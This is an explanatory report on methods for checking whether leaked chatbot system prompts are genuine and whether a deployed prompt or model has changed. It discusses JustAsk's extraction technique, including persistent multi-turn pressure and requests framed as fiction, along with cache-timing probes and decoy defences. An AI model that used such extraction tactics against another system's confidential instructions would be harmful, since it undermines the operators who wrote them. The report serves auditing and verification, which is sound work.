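Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RepeatLeakage*, tried to authenticate leaks in a different way. They argue that a model asked to repeat text relies on its context rather than on knowledge stored in its weights, so a repeated prompt deserves high confidence. To test this, they gave three open models factual sentences to complete or repeat, and added noise to the internal representation of one noun at a time. On one set of facts, the noise cut Llama-3's probability of the right first token from 0.92 to 0.40 when the model was completing the sentence, but only from 0.75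 to 0.69 when it was repeating the sentence.

The researchers scored only the first token of each repetition and added noise only to later tokens, so a model could do well by copying one undamaged token. The results fit the idea that models copy from context when they can. But the models always had a sentence to repeat, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when asked to repeat instructions that don't exist.

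### The case for JustAsk's check

JustAsk, the automated extraction system, applies the agreement check on a larger scale. It computes the cosine similarity between two attempts that used the same technique (self-consistency) and between two that used different techniques (cross-skill consistency). The final score is the average:

consistency = (self-consistency + cross-skill consistency) / 2

A score of at least 0.7 counts as a successful extraction.

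Zheng and colleagues checked some recovered texts against independent copies. In the table below, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, respectively. A subagent is a helper that the main agent assigns part of a job.

| Target | Source of the ground truth | Similarity to the recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's "Explore" subagent | Text decompiled from the software package | 0.94 |
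| Grok 4.1 Fast | Prompt published by xAI | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI | Public source code | 0.872 |
| Codex CLI | Public source code | 0.671 |

This is evidence that JustAsk can recover the substance of a hidden prompt, and a later comparison adds to it. After Claude Code's source leaked in March 2026, System Prompt Open put the accuracy of the team's January extractions at 85–95%. But one recovery missed two entire sections and about 40% of the detailed points on coding style, and another added short reasons that were not in the source. A mostly genuine recovery can therefore include invented sentences, and a reader without the source could not identify them.

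However, all the targets in the table certainly had prompts, so the comparisons provide little evidence about targets that might not have one. Grok was also an unusually easy case, since it was the only one of the 41 commercial models whose recovered text Zheng and colleagues graded as verbatim.

Their most general argument is that consistency and similarity to the real prompt had a correlation of 0.94 over the course of multi-turn extractions with known prompts. If both numbers rise as a conversation goes on, they will correlate strongly whether or not consistency can be used to tell a recovered prompt from an invented one. Again, they included no condition with an empty prompt.

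Zheng and colleagues built each known prompt for their defence experiment from the identity and guidelines that the same model had produced in the earlier black-box extractions. If a model's description of itself came from its training, the planted prompt contained things the model would have produced anyway, so the model could score well without copying the prompt. This overlap may explain some of the similarity that remained under the strongest defence, where every model stayed above 0.5.

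### Why nearly everything passes

All 41 commercial models passed the check. The lowest score was 0.715, just above the threshold, which Zheng and colleagues chose after looking at the distribution of scores. Five models had a cross-skill consistency below 0.7 and passed only because their self-consistency raised the average.

The origin of the scores is unclear. The results table gives self-consistency and cross-skill consistency scores for every model, but according to its caption, the team recorded self-consistency for 2 models and cross-skill consistency for 32. The table also lists both scores for MiniMax M2.1, although the log for that model describes a single attempt that needed no further validation.

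Many of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt to find. Zheng and colleagues reached all of them through OpenRouter and do not report which ones came with a provider's prompt. Of the 41, 29 were open-weight models or community fine-tunes. Developers who call such models through an API normally supply their own system prompt, so many of the 29 probably had little or no hidden text in their input. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the 29, whose format includes a short system message.

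The same doubt applies to some of the closed models. Claude Opus 4.5 first described its identity and principles but denied having a verbatim document. That may have been true, since Anthropic does not apply the prompt updates for its apps to the API. JustAsk kept asking and, in a five-turn conversation, obtained a general account of the model's behaviour, which it counted as a success with a consistency of 0.874. It also counted a success for GPT-5.2-codex, with a consistency of 0.828, after an eleven-turn conversation in which its last turns were requests for a template presented as fictional.

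Generic text easily passes a similarity test because generic descriptions resemble each other. In the paper's example, two texts name the same developer and describe an assistant that aims to be helpful, safe and honest and declines harmful requests. Their similarity is 0.891, slightly higher than the similarity between Grok's recovered prompt and its real one. Since 68% of the recovered texts contained only generic material like this, we would expect high agreement whether or not the chatbots had hidden prompts.

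Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer, which is the clearest sign that the check accepts invented text. Six of the eleven never gave the right one, and three gave it only when challenged with information about the API endpoint. StepFun's Step3 named StepFun under one technique, DeepSeek under three and OpenAI under another, but still passed the check with a score of 0.770. StepFun is unlikely to have written a prompt telling its model that OpenAI made it. Zheng and colleagues attribute such mistakes to training on other models' outputs, so at least this part of the text came from the weights.

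A stricter threshold would not fix the problem, because a model can be consistently wrong about itself. Only 19 of the 41 models pass at 0.85, but these include models from Arcee, Mistral and TNG Tech, all of which are on the paper's list of models that named the wrong developer.

The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of chatbots with a hidden prompt pass an agreement check, and that 95% of chatbots without one pass too. The likelihood ratio for the insertion claim is then

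0.98 / 0.95 = 1.03

Someone who began at 50% would move to 50.8%. Failing the check would be more informative, with a ratio of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, but failures would be rare. The true pass rate for chatbots without a prompt is unknown because Zheng and colleagues did not measure it. They acknowledge that, without public ground truth, consistency measures agreement and not accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with their claim of full or near-complete recovery from all 41 models.

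### Testing with an empty prompt and a planted one

The missing number is fairly easy to estimate. An investigator can ask the same model the same questions through its API, with no system prompt, and count how often it produces the suspicious text anyway. That rate estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio when the alternative is a chatbot with no prompt. To estimate the numerator, she can plant a prompt that contains the text and count again, as the Nevan experiment did with its random codes.

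The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. The railway customer already knows that Norvale's chatbot has some instructions, since it introduces itself as Norvale's travel assistant. She wants to know whether they include a line against coaches, so her baseline should be a similar prompt without that line. Suppose she knows which model Norvale uses and runs each set-up 100 times, always asking her original question. The results here are invented.

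| System prompt in the test | Runs that print a line against coaches |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 100 |
| Railway assistant, no line about coaches | 8 of 100 |
| Railway assistant, with the line | 60 of 100 |

A railway prompt makes the model more likely to invent a rule about coaches, because such a rule would suit a railway company. The ratio for the content claim is therefore 60/8 = 7.5. If she had used the empty prompt as her baseline, she would have got 60/2 = 30 and been far too confident. With her original odds of 1 to 4, a ratio of 7.5 gives odds of about 1.9 to 1, or a probability of 65%.

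If an event never occurs in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), so a count of zero would not make the ratio infinite. With no invented lines in 100 runs, the rate could be as high as about 3%, and the ratio would be at least about 20 if the numerator stayed at 60%.

These controls work only if the test resembles the product. Norvale may use a different version of the model, and a provider may add text even when the developer leaves the system prompt blank. An investigator can be sure the prompt is empty only when she runs an open-weight model on her own machine and can read the whole input. The planted text should also differ from what the model says about itself by default. The known prompts in the JustAsk defence experiment did not differ enough.

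### Details that a model could not guess

Some details are strong evidence even without a control, because a model is very unlikely to have invented them. The most common example is today's date. A model's weights are fixed before the conversation and can't track time, so a model that reliably gives the right date must be getting it from its input.

Zhang and colleagues obtained such details from real products by asking for the instructions in other languages and translating the answers back into English. ChatGPT's answers in German, Korean, Portuguese and Chinese all gave the date as 1 November 2023. Bing Chat's answers included the names of two tools and the type of input each one took. The text recovered from Google's Bard described a large language model that could write poems and translate languages, but included no date or tool names. Zhang and colleagues treat the four versions of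 this text as consistent extractions because they broadly agreed, but Bard could have written all of them without a system prompt.

A correct date shows that something put it into the input, but it is much weaker evidence that the sentences around it are accurate. For example, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt all had the correct date, Wednesday 13 March 2024, and closely matched a version dated 4 March that an Anthropic employee had posted online. But all three lacked the same three sentences and contained an extra passage about links and videos. The missing sentences concerned controversial topics, stereotyping and views that Claude might disagree with, which are the instructions that someone investigating political slant would look for.

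Zhang and colleagues suggest that Anthropic changed the prompt in between. That is plausible, but the model might instead have left the sentences out every time. Both explanations predict agreement between the three languages, so that agreement can't show which one is right.

A model may also repeat tool names from memory, because the tool names in a leaked prompt can enter the training data of later models. The best details are therefore both hard to guess and newer than the model's training data. An investigator who writes the prompt herself can include a random code, which an invented prompt would almost never contain. Zheng and colleagues tried a test of this kind in earlier versions of their experiment by planting secrets such as API keys, but dropped them because they were impractical to extract and rare in real prompts.

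### Predicting answers that nobody has asked for yet

The customer can also test a recovered prompt by checking whether the chatbot follows it. Suppose Norvale's chatbot prints "Mention the loyalty card when the customer asks about price". She can open a new chat, ask what a ticket costs and see whether the card comes up. She should also ask the model the same question with a railway prompt that lacks the line. If the card appears in 45 of 50 answers from Norvale's chatbot and in 1 of 50 from the control (again, invented numbers), the recovered line describes something specific to the product.

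This test is poor at confirming generic prompts because the behavior they call for is common. Nearly every commercial chatbot declines to help with crime, so a refusal does not show that a recovered instruction to refuse is real.

Li and colleagues use a related measure, which they call functionality. They run a model with the original prompt and with the recovered one, ask both the same ordinary questions and compare the answers:

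functionality = similarity(answers with the original prompt, answers with the recovered prompt)

An outsider can adapt this without knowing the original prompt, because the deployed chatbot supplies the first set of answers. But she needs a good idea of which model the product uses. Zhang and colleagues tested whether recovered prompts could help identify the model. They set up 60 chatbots from six models, ran the recovered prompt on each candidate model, and picked the one whose answers were closest to the chatbot's. They identified the right model 71.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. So even an exact prompt may fail to reproduce a chatbot's answers if the investigator runs it on the wrong model.

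Successful predictions can also mislead, because a model might describe a habit from its training as though it were an instruction and then behave as described. Arbitrary details reduce this risk. Training on general conversation may well teach a model to give short answers to simple questions, but it gives the model no reason to mention Norvale's loyalty card.

### How similarity scores mislead

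Even when the original prompt is known, judging whether a recovered prompt is accurate takes more care than a single score suggests. Li and colleagues compared two candidate recoveries with a prompt that instructs an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One recovery keeps nearly all the wording but instructs the agent to refuse each of these tasks. The other gives the right instruction in different words, laid out with markup tags.

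| Measure (out of 100) | Reversed meaning | Faithful restatement |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L (longest run of words in the same order, gaps allowed) | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR (matching words, including related forms) | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 96.72 | 86.53 |

The reversed prompt scores higher on every measure. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR scores rise with shared wording, and adding a few refusals leaves most of the words in place. BERTScore compares learned representations of words and is meant to capture meaning, but it also gives the wrong text a higher score. The example does not include the whole-text cosine similarity that JustAsk uses, so it does not show that JustAsk would get the same result. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a high embedding score as proof that two prompts give a model the same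 instructions.

Li and colleagues recommend giving more weight to sentence-level similarity and to matches between key terms. Key terms help show whether a recovery includes the right tools and subjects, but they may not reveal a reversal either, because "calendar", "meetings" and "summary" appear whether the agent must perform the tasks or refuse them. The functionality test would reveal the reversal as soon as someone asked the agent about next week's meetings.

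A recovered prompt can also count as a match despite smaller errors. One test prompt used by Zhang and colleagues told a model to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The recovered version left out "or equal to", which changes the answer for exactly 0.5, but it contained 90.9% of the original tokens and counted as an approximate match. Another recovery passed with 90.7% although it included an invented instruction to write a program. Their measure counts how much of the real prompt appears in the recovered text, so additions don't lower the score. The accuracy of a particular sentence matters more than the score for the whole prompt to someone who wants to quote that sentence.

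### When the copied text is a decoy

A provider can also make extraction return text that is consistent but wrong. The simplest way is to include a dummy prompt for the model to give out. Li and colleagues built this defence into some of their test prompts.

ProxyPrompt, a 2025 defence, replaces the written system prompt with learned numbers, as SysVec does. Zheng and colleagues describe how the provider trains this substitute on representative user questions, adjusting it directly through the model's weights, so that the model keeps doing its job while the original wording stays hidden. If a user asks for the instructions, the model can only put the substitute into words. A provider that runs its own model can install this defence, but users of an ordinary API cannot, because the API accepts system prompts only as text.

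*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* looks for a replacement that produces the same behaviour as the original prompt but contains no information that someone could use to work out the original's contents. On eight measures of similarity, the answers produced with the replacement were comparable to those produced with the original.

Agreement between attempts doesn't rule out these defences, since a stable substitute can produce the same text each time. An empty-prompt control could even mislead the customer further, by correctly showing that the model would not have invented the text on its own. It is more useful to test whether the recovered text predicts the chatbot's behaviour. If the customer gives the text to the same model as an ordinary system prompt and the answers differ clearly from the deployed chatbot's, she has reason to doubt that she has found the instructions that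 matter.

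## Token counts, response times and exposed files as evidence of hidden text

A provider can train a chatbot to refuse requests for its instructions, or give it a decoy to recite. The side effects of a long prompt are harder to hide. Many APIs report how many tokens the model read, and processing those tokens takes time. Some companies also put their prompts in software or web pages that users download, so anyone who knows where to look can read them.

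### Counting tokens that the user did not write

An API response usually includes a usage record, which developers need because they pay by the token. The example in OpenAI's *How to format inputs to ChatGPT models*, a knock-knock joke, lists 35 prompt tokens and 3 completion tokens. If the record covers everything the model read, subtraction gives the length of the hidden text:

hidden tokens = reported input tokens − tokens the user typed − formatting tokens

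The formatting tokens are the special markers around each message. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Prompt tokens usage seems too high*, there are 7 for the first message and 4 for each later message, though the numbers may differ for other models.

Suppose Norvale's website reports 1,050 input tokens for the customer's question about Harwick, which is 12 tokens long and opens a new chat. Then:

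1,050 − 12 − 7 = 1,031

The model received 1,031 tokens that the user did not write. That total includes any tool descriptions and memory, so the system prompt could be much shorter. The count is evidence that text was inserted, but not of what the text contains.

Providers document some of the text they add. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the API adds a system prompt to requests with tools. This prompt is 286 tokens long for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 when a tool call is optional, and 406 for Haiku 5.5 when the developer requires one. In Anthropic's *Token counting*, a request with a one-line question about the weather and one short tool description comes to 403 tokens, so the added prompt probably makes up most of the total. xAI's *Billing* states that xAI's endpoints add predefined tokens, so the reported count is higher than the count from the company's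 own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens).

Investigators also need to know what each token count covers. In September 2026, xAI clarified that the "input_tokens" field in one of its APIs leaves out tokens served from a cache (Tech Dev Notes, *xAI Docs*, 2026). A long system prompt is the text most likely to be cached, because every conversation starts with it. If 1,024 of Norvale's 1,050 tokens came from the cache, such a field would show 26, and the subtraction would leave only 7 unexplained tokens unless the customer first added the cached tokens back.

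### A hidden prompt or a different tokenizer

The investigator may also find a surplus because she counted her own text with the wrong tokenizer. She can check by sending messages of different lengths. A fixed hidden prompt adds the same number of tokens each time, while a different tokenizer adds a number proportional to the message's length. The table compares Norvale, which has 1,031 hidden tokens, with a chatbot that has no hidden text but whose tokenizer produces 30% more tokens than hers.

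| Message length by her count | Reported with the hidden prompt | Reported with the different tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,050 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 2,038 | 1,307 |
| 10,000 | 11,038 | 13,007 |

A single measurement could mislead her badly. With a message of 3,437 tokens, both explanations predict the same surplus of 1,031.

Matrix's *We built perfect cache. Anthropic broke it from the server* (2026) describes a token-count discrepancy that the developers of Matrix, a program for running AI agents, found in April 2026. They sent an identical request to Claude Opus 4.6 from two accounts. Anthropic's counting endpoint gave 236,678 tokens for both. The model endpoint reported the same figure for one account but 304,306 for the other, a surplus of 67,628 tokens. When they replayed a conversation from several earlier points, the surplus was always around 30%, so they thought a tokenizer change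 was more likely than a hidden prompt. According to a later version of Anthropic's documentation, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones, which would explain the gap if Anthropic was already using it for some accounts.

### When the count comes from a reseller

A high token count is even weaker evidence of hidden text when the company reporting it profits from a higher number. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays, companies that resell access to other providers' models. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At the six relays where the researchers could check account balances, the charges matched the reported counts at the listed prices, even when a count included extra tokens. The researchers could not see what the relays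 sent to the model, so they could not tell whether the relays had added long prompts or inflated the counts.

A comparison with the official API also misses any text that its provider adds to both requests. The provider can add such text even when developers write their own system prompt. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) told GPT-5 through the API to speak French and asked for the date. It gave the correct date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the text that supplied the date.

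For open-weight models, investigators can avoid this problem by running the public tokenizer with the formatting included. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether API providers serve the models they advertise, used token counts as an independent way to detect system prompts that third-party providers had added. The counts were consistent with the cases where the study's own test, based on a model's choice of tools, disagreed with an older test based on the text of its replies. A hidden prompt could explain such a disagreement because it changes a model's wording more readily than its choice of tools. Even with the right tokenizer, a surplus may not come from real text, since a provider could add a fixed number of tokens to every bill.

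### Missing and approximate counts

Most people use chatbots through apps that don't show token counts. The code editor Cursor shows a token breakdown, but it estimates the counts by dividing the number of characters by four, according to a reply in the forum thread *Abnormal token count at context usage report/conversation*. The part labelled as the user's message also includes system instructions and other text that Cursor attaches, so a short request can appear to be 1,768 tokens long.

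Developers can see token counts but can't always tell what explains them. In the Google forum thread *Gemini Live API Reports Triple Prompt Token Consumption*, a developer reports 154 tokens from the counting endpoint and 1,247 from the Live API, before the user had sent any audio. The two figures came from different Gemini models, so the extra 1,093 tokens could be hidden text or a difference in how tokens were counted.

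A surplus of zero does not rule out hidden text either. An earlier version of Anthropic's page on token counting stated that customers do not pay for tokens the system adds, so an investigator working from a bill would miss them. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *Consuming more tokens than expected for image* claimed that text OpenAI added to image requests disappeared from the reported usage if the developer supplied a system message. This claim is weak evidence about OpenAI, but providers could design their accounting this way.

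Where a reliable count exists, it is also a good check on a prompt that someone has extracted. Suppose that nothing but the system prompt accounts for Norvale's 1,031 tokens, and that the chatbot prints a text within 10 tokens of that length. A genuine copy might come that close 80% of the time. If an invented prompt were equally likely to have any length from 200 to 1,200 tokens, it would do so only 21 times in 1,001, or 2.1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then

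0.80 / 0.021 ≈ 38

The percentages are made up, but the ratio is far higher than agreement between attempts usually provides. A short decoy would fail this check because the real instructions also add to the token count, but a copy with one sentence altered would pass if that sentence stayed about the same length.

### What response times can reveal

A model must process its whole input before writing the first token of a reply, so a longer hidden prompt means a longer wait. But the wait also depends on the network, the hardware and the number of other users, so response time alone is a poor measure of a prompt's length. Caching has a more distinctive effect, because the server can reuse stored work and reply sooner when a new request starts with the same tokens as an earlier one.

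Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this effect to test 17 API providers in September and October 2024. To produce a cache hit, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another that shared its first 95%, and timed the first token of the second reply. To produce a miss, they timed a fresh random prompt. They collected 250 timings of each kind and calculated

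*D* = max over *t* of [*F*(hit, *t*) − *F*(miss, *t*)]

where *F* is the share of replies whose first token arrived within time *t*. Without caching, the two sets of timings should follow the same distribution and *D* should be small. Gu and colleagues concluded that a provider used caching only if a gap as large as the one they saw had less than a one in 100 million probability of arising by chance.

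Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers. At seven of these, a prompt from one customer sped up replies to a different customer, so the timing could reveal what someone else had recently sent. They told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. The results therefore describe the APIs as they were in 2024.

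The audit could also miss real caching. DeepSeek's API reported cache hits in its responses, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in timing. On three other APIs, detection was fairly stable for prompts above about 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance for shorter ones. Norvale's 1,031 hidden tokens would be close to that threshold.

A more basic obstacle to finding a hidden prompt this way is that every message to Norvale's chatbot starts with Norvale's text, so the railway customer has no version without it to time. Similarly, default system prompts did not affect Gu and colleagues' results because they came before every test prompt, whether it was a cache hit or a miss. The customer could instead guess Norvale's text, send it through the model provider's API and see whether the reply comes unusually fast. This would work only if the provider shared its cache between customers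 and her guess matched from the first token, including any tool descriptions. Even then, a fast reply would suggest that somebody, not necessarily Norvale, had recently sent that text.

Guessing an unknown prompt one token at a time is even harder. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single extra cached token, and one wrong guess invalidates all the later ones. Each attempt also caches the guess, so a repeated attempt may get a fast reply only because of the first one. An earlier simulation recovered prompts, but it ran without network delays and needed over 200 measurements per token on average.

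If an API reports cached tokens, there is no need to measure response times. If a customer's first message is 12 tokens long and the record lists 1,024 tokens read from the cache, she has good evidence that someone else's text came before hers, unless the record is wrong.

### Prompts inside client software

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI run on the user's computer. They assemble instructions, tool descriptions and messages there and send them to a model on the company's servers, so the part of the prompt they assemble passes through a machine the user controls. Zheng and colleagues took some of their ground truth from the files of these three tools.

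A file from an official package is strong evidence for the content claim, because the text does not depend on a model's account of itself. The file also shows that the company distributed the text, but not that the model received it in a particular conversation. A package can contain prompts for many situations. Claude Code's, for example, includes one for its "Explore" subagent, which the program may never have used. Some passages may belong to features that are switched off, and the user may have a different version installed. The server can also add text that is not in the package.

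A user can see what the program sent in a conversation by recording the request as it leaves her computer, but the recording won't include any text the server adds later.

### The instructions on WhatsApp's help pages

In October 2026 Wired reported that Meta's WhatsApp had exposed instructions for its support chatbot on public web pages. Redact, a privacy company, had examined all 545 pages connected to the help centre and found 102 blocks of instructions on 80 of them, according to Clubic's *WhatsApp masquait dans ses pages d'aide des instructions*. The blocks did not appear on screen, but anyone could read them in the pages' source code.

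Most of them were routine, such as instructions to explain a term or refer the user to another page. But a block on the page about deleting an account told the chatbot not to recommend contacting any data protection authority or regulator. Another, on the page about reporting and blocking, told it not to cite privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR to users who mentioned lawyers or legal action, even if the users brought up those laws themselves. Clubic points out that WhatsApp's own European privacy policy informs users of their right to complain to a regulator.

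There is very good evidence that the pages contained these instructions. РБК-Україна's *Скандальний злив коду* reports that journalists found the same text in copies of the pages archived on 9 October, so readers don't have to rely on Redact's word. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026) reports that WhatsApp's spokesman, Joshua Breckman, also acknowledged that the text was for the company's chatbot. He blamed a technical error for the exposure and said the company wants its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. His statement supports the claim that the company wrote the text, though it does not identify who wrote or approved the sentence about regulators.

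It is less clear which conversations included the instructions. The code labelled them "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", which suggests that software passed each block of instructions to the model along with its help page. If so, someone asking how to delete an account after losing a phone might have triggered the sentence about regulators, but most users would not have. The sentence would then have reached the model in a retrieved document, not in the system prompt. Other companies' chatbots may also have read the instructions if they opened the pages. Breckman did not confirm this or rule it out.

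The source code does not show whether the hidden block caused the chatbot's responses either. Testing that would require comparing them with responses from the same model and help page without the block. Meta had removed the text from the pages by 18 October, but it could still be giving the chatbot the same instructions somewhere outsiders cannot see.

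## Statistical tests for a change of prompt or model

The railway customer could tell without a formal test that Norvale's chatbot had changed, because mentions of the coach fell from 40 answers in 50 to 3. Most changes are less obvious, and two batches from an unchanged chatbot will also differ a little because its answers vary between attempts. A two-sample test estimates whether two batches differ by more than this variation would produce.

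### The null hypothesis

The test starts from a null hypothesis, which is an assumption of no difference that the data may contradict. If *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that one endpoint gives answer *y* to question *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for another endpoint, the null hypothesis is

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every test question *x* and every answer *y*

The two endpoints can be two services whose providers claim to run the same model, or the same chatbot in February and in March. In the second case, the customer must have saved answers in February, because she cannot go back and collect them once she becomes suspicious.

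In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test whether an API serves the model it advertises. The choice of reference determines what counts as a difference. When they audited companies that host Meta's open Llama models, they compared each endpoint with two copies of Meta's weights, one at full numerical precision and one at half. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both, because half precision is common and they did not want to treat it as a fault.

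### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Suppose that φ(*y*) is a list of numbers that describes an answer *y*, such as how often each word appears in it. Averaging these lists over the answers from *P* gives a profile μ(*P*), and doing the same for *Q* gives μ(*Q*). The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the two profiles are. Gao and colleagues define it as the squared distance:

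MMD = |μ(*P*) − μ(*Q*)|² = μ(*P*)·μ(*P*) + μ(*Q*)·μ(*Q*) − 2 μ(*P*)·μ(*Q*)

Each product on the right is an average over pairs of answers. For example, μ(*P*)·μ(*P*) is the average of φ(*p*)·φ(*p*′), where *p* and *p*′ are two independent answers from *P*. The investigator therefore never has to write out the lists. She only needs a kernel, a function *k*(*a*, *b*) = φ(*a*)·φ(*b*) that scores how similar two answers are:

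MMD = average *k*(*p*, *p*′) + average *k*(*q*, *q*′) − 2 × average *k*(*p*, *q*)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The MMD grows when answers are more similar to others in their own set than to answers in the other set.

The simplest kernel is 1 when two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose the customer asks Norvale's chatbot to recommend the train or the coach in one word. In February it says "train" and "coach" half the time each, and in March it says "train" 90% of the time.

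| Two answers drawn from | Probability that they match |
|---|---|
| February and February | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| March and March | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| February and March | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 |

MMD = 0.50 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32

With this kernel, the profiles are the shares of each answer, so (0.5 − 0.9)² + (0.5 − 0.1)² gives the same figure.

Counting exact matches works poorly for long answers, because a chatbot rarely writes the same paragraph twice and nearly every pair would score 0. Gao and colleagues use a string kernel based on the Hamming distance. The kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. Compared word by word, "The train is cheaper" and "The coach is cheaper" match in three positions out of four. Pairs of answers to different questions score 0, so the test only compares answers to the same question.

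This kernel is fast but crude. "The train is cheaper" and "Usually the train is cheaper" don't match at any position, because the extra word shifts every other word by one position.

### From a distance to a p-value

The estimated MMD between two batches from an unchanged chatbot will almost never be exactly zero, so the customer needs to know how large it could be by chance. A permutation test estimates this in four steps.

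1. Calculate the MMD between the February answers and the March answers.
2. Put all the answers in one pile, shuffle them, and deal them into two new piles of the original sizes. If nothing has changed, the month on each answer is an arbitrary label, so a shuffled split is as likely as the real one.
3. Calculate the MMD between the new piles, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the real one.

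If ten one-word answers split 5 to 5 one month and 9 to 1 the next, the p-value is 0.14. About one shuffle in seven gives a difference at least that large, so the customer should not conclude that anything has changed. With 50 answers from each month in the same proportions, the p-value falls to about 0.00002.

Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, which limits false alarms to 5% of tests on unchanged endpoints. A daily test would therefore produce about 18 false alarms a year on average. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) face a similar problem in *You've Changed* because they test many features of the same texts separately, including sentiment and variety of vocabulary. One remedy they use is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For a year of daily tests, the threshold would be 0.05/365, or about 0.00014.

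A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured power by altering five open models in known ways, chiefly by quantizing them (storing the weights at lower precision) or adding a watermark to their output. They asked each model to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles. With an average of ten answers per fragment, the test using a string kernel had a median power of 77.4%. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test is therefore about 15 times as likely to report a difference when there is one as when there isn't (a likelihood ratio of 0.774/0.05).

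The test also detected a change in Llama-3 8B's continuations of Wikipedia articles after the model was briefly retrained on computer code. A change made for one purpose can therefore show up in answers about something else.

In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints at nine companies as differing from Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but the test could not show why.

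### Tests that need fewer queries or different access

Model Equality Testing needs hundreds of answers for each test, which becomes expensive if someone checks an endpoint every hour. It also sends the same questions repeatedly, so a dishonest provider could recognise them and route them to the genuine model. Later tests address these problems but have other requirements.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test in which the investigator sends the API 100 ordinary questions, once each, and collects 100 answers to each question from her own copy of the model. She then uses her copy to score how predictable each answer is. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank in the copy's list of likely next tokens, so an answer made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.

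For each question, she records the percentile of the API's answer among the 100 local ones. If the API runs the same model, its answers should fall anywhere in the local range with equal probability, so the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + sum over *i* of ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*(*i*))²

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r*(*i*) is the *i*-th smallest percentile. For four questions with percentiles of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ω² is 0.02. For percentiles of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, all at the high end, ω² is 0.78. Values above roughly 0.46 occur by chance about 5% of the time.

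This test needs only one API call per question, but it also requires the model's weights. It can therefore be used on an open model hosted by a company, but cannot be used on Claude or ChatGPT, whose weights are not public.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) take a different approach in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Their method, B3IT, looks only at the first token of the answer, and uses inputs on which the model's two best candidates for that token are nearly tied. If the scores of the two candidates differ by δ and the temperature is *T*, the leading one appears with probability

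1 / (1 + e^(−δ/*T*))

When two candidates are exactly tied, each appears half the time at any positive temperature. If a tiny change to the model moves δ from 0 to 0.01, the leading candidate's share at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. For an input with one clear leader, the same change has no visible effect at low temperature.

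To find near-ties, B3IT sends very short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different first tokens. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. Later checks need only three samples from each of five inputs. A single input gives little evidence, since three samples from an even split are identical 25% of the time, but combining the inputs reduces this noise.

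Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models whose weights they had altered by fine-tuning (a small amount of further training), deleting some weights or adding random noise. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly monitoring, which cost $2.20 for a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to zero temperature, reached 0.88 and cost $67, about 30 times as much.

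They then searched 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models, and found usable inputs on 78% of the endpoints. In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed that one of these changes came from redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, also keep the answers short. They ask a model to pick from a fixed set of letters, numbers or colours, because each model's choices follow a stable and distinctive pattern. Five such questions and 250 requests were enough to detect most substitutions among 16 models. The test cost between a third of a cent and five cents for the four models they priced.

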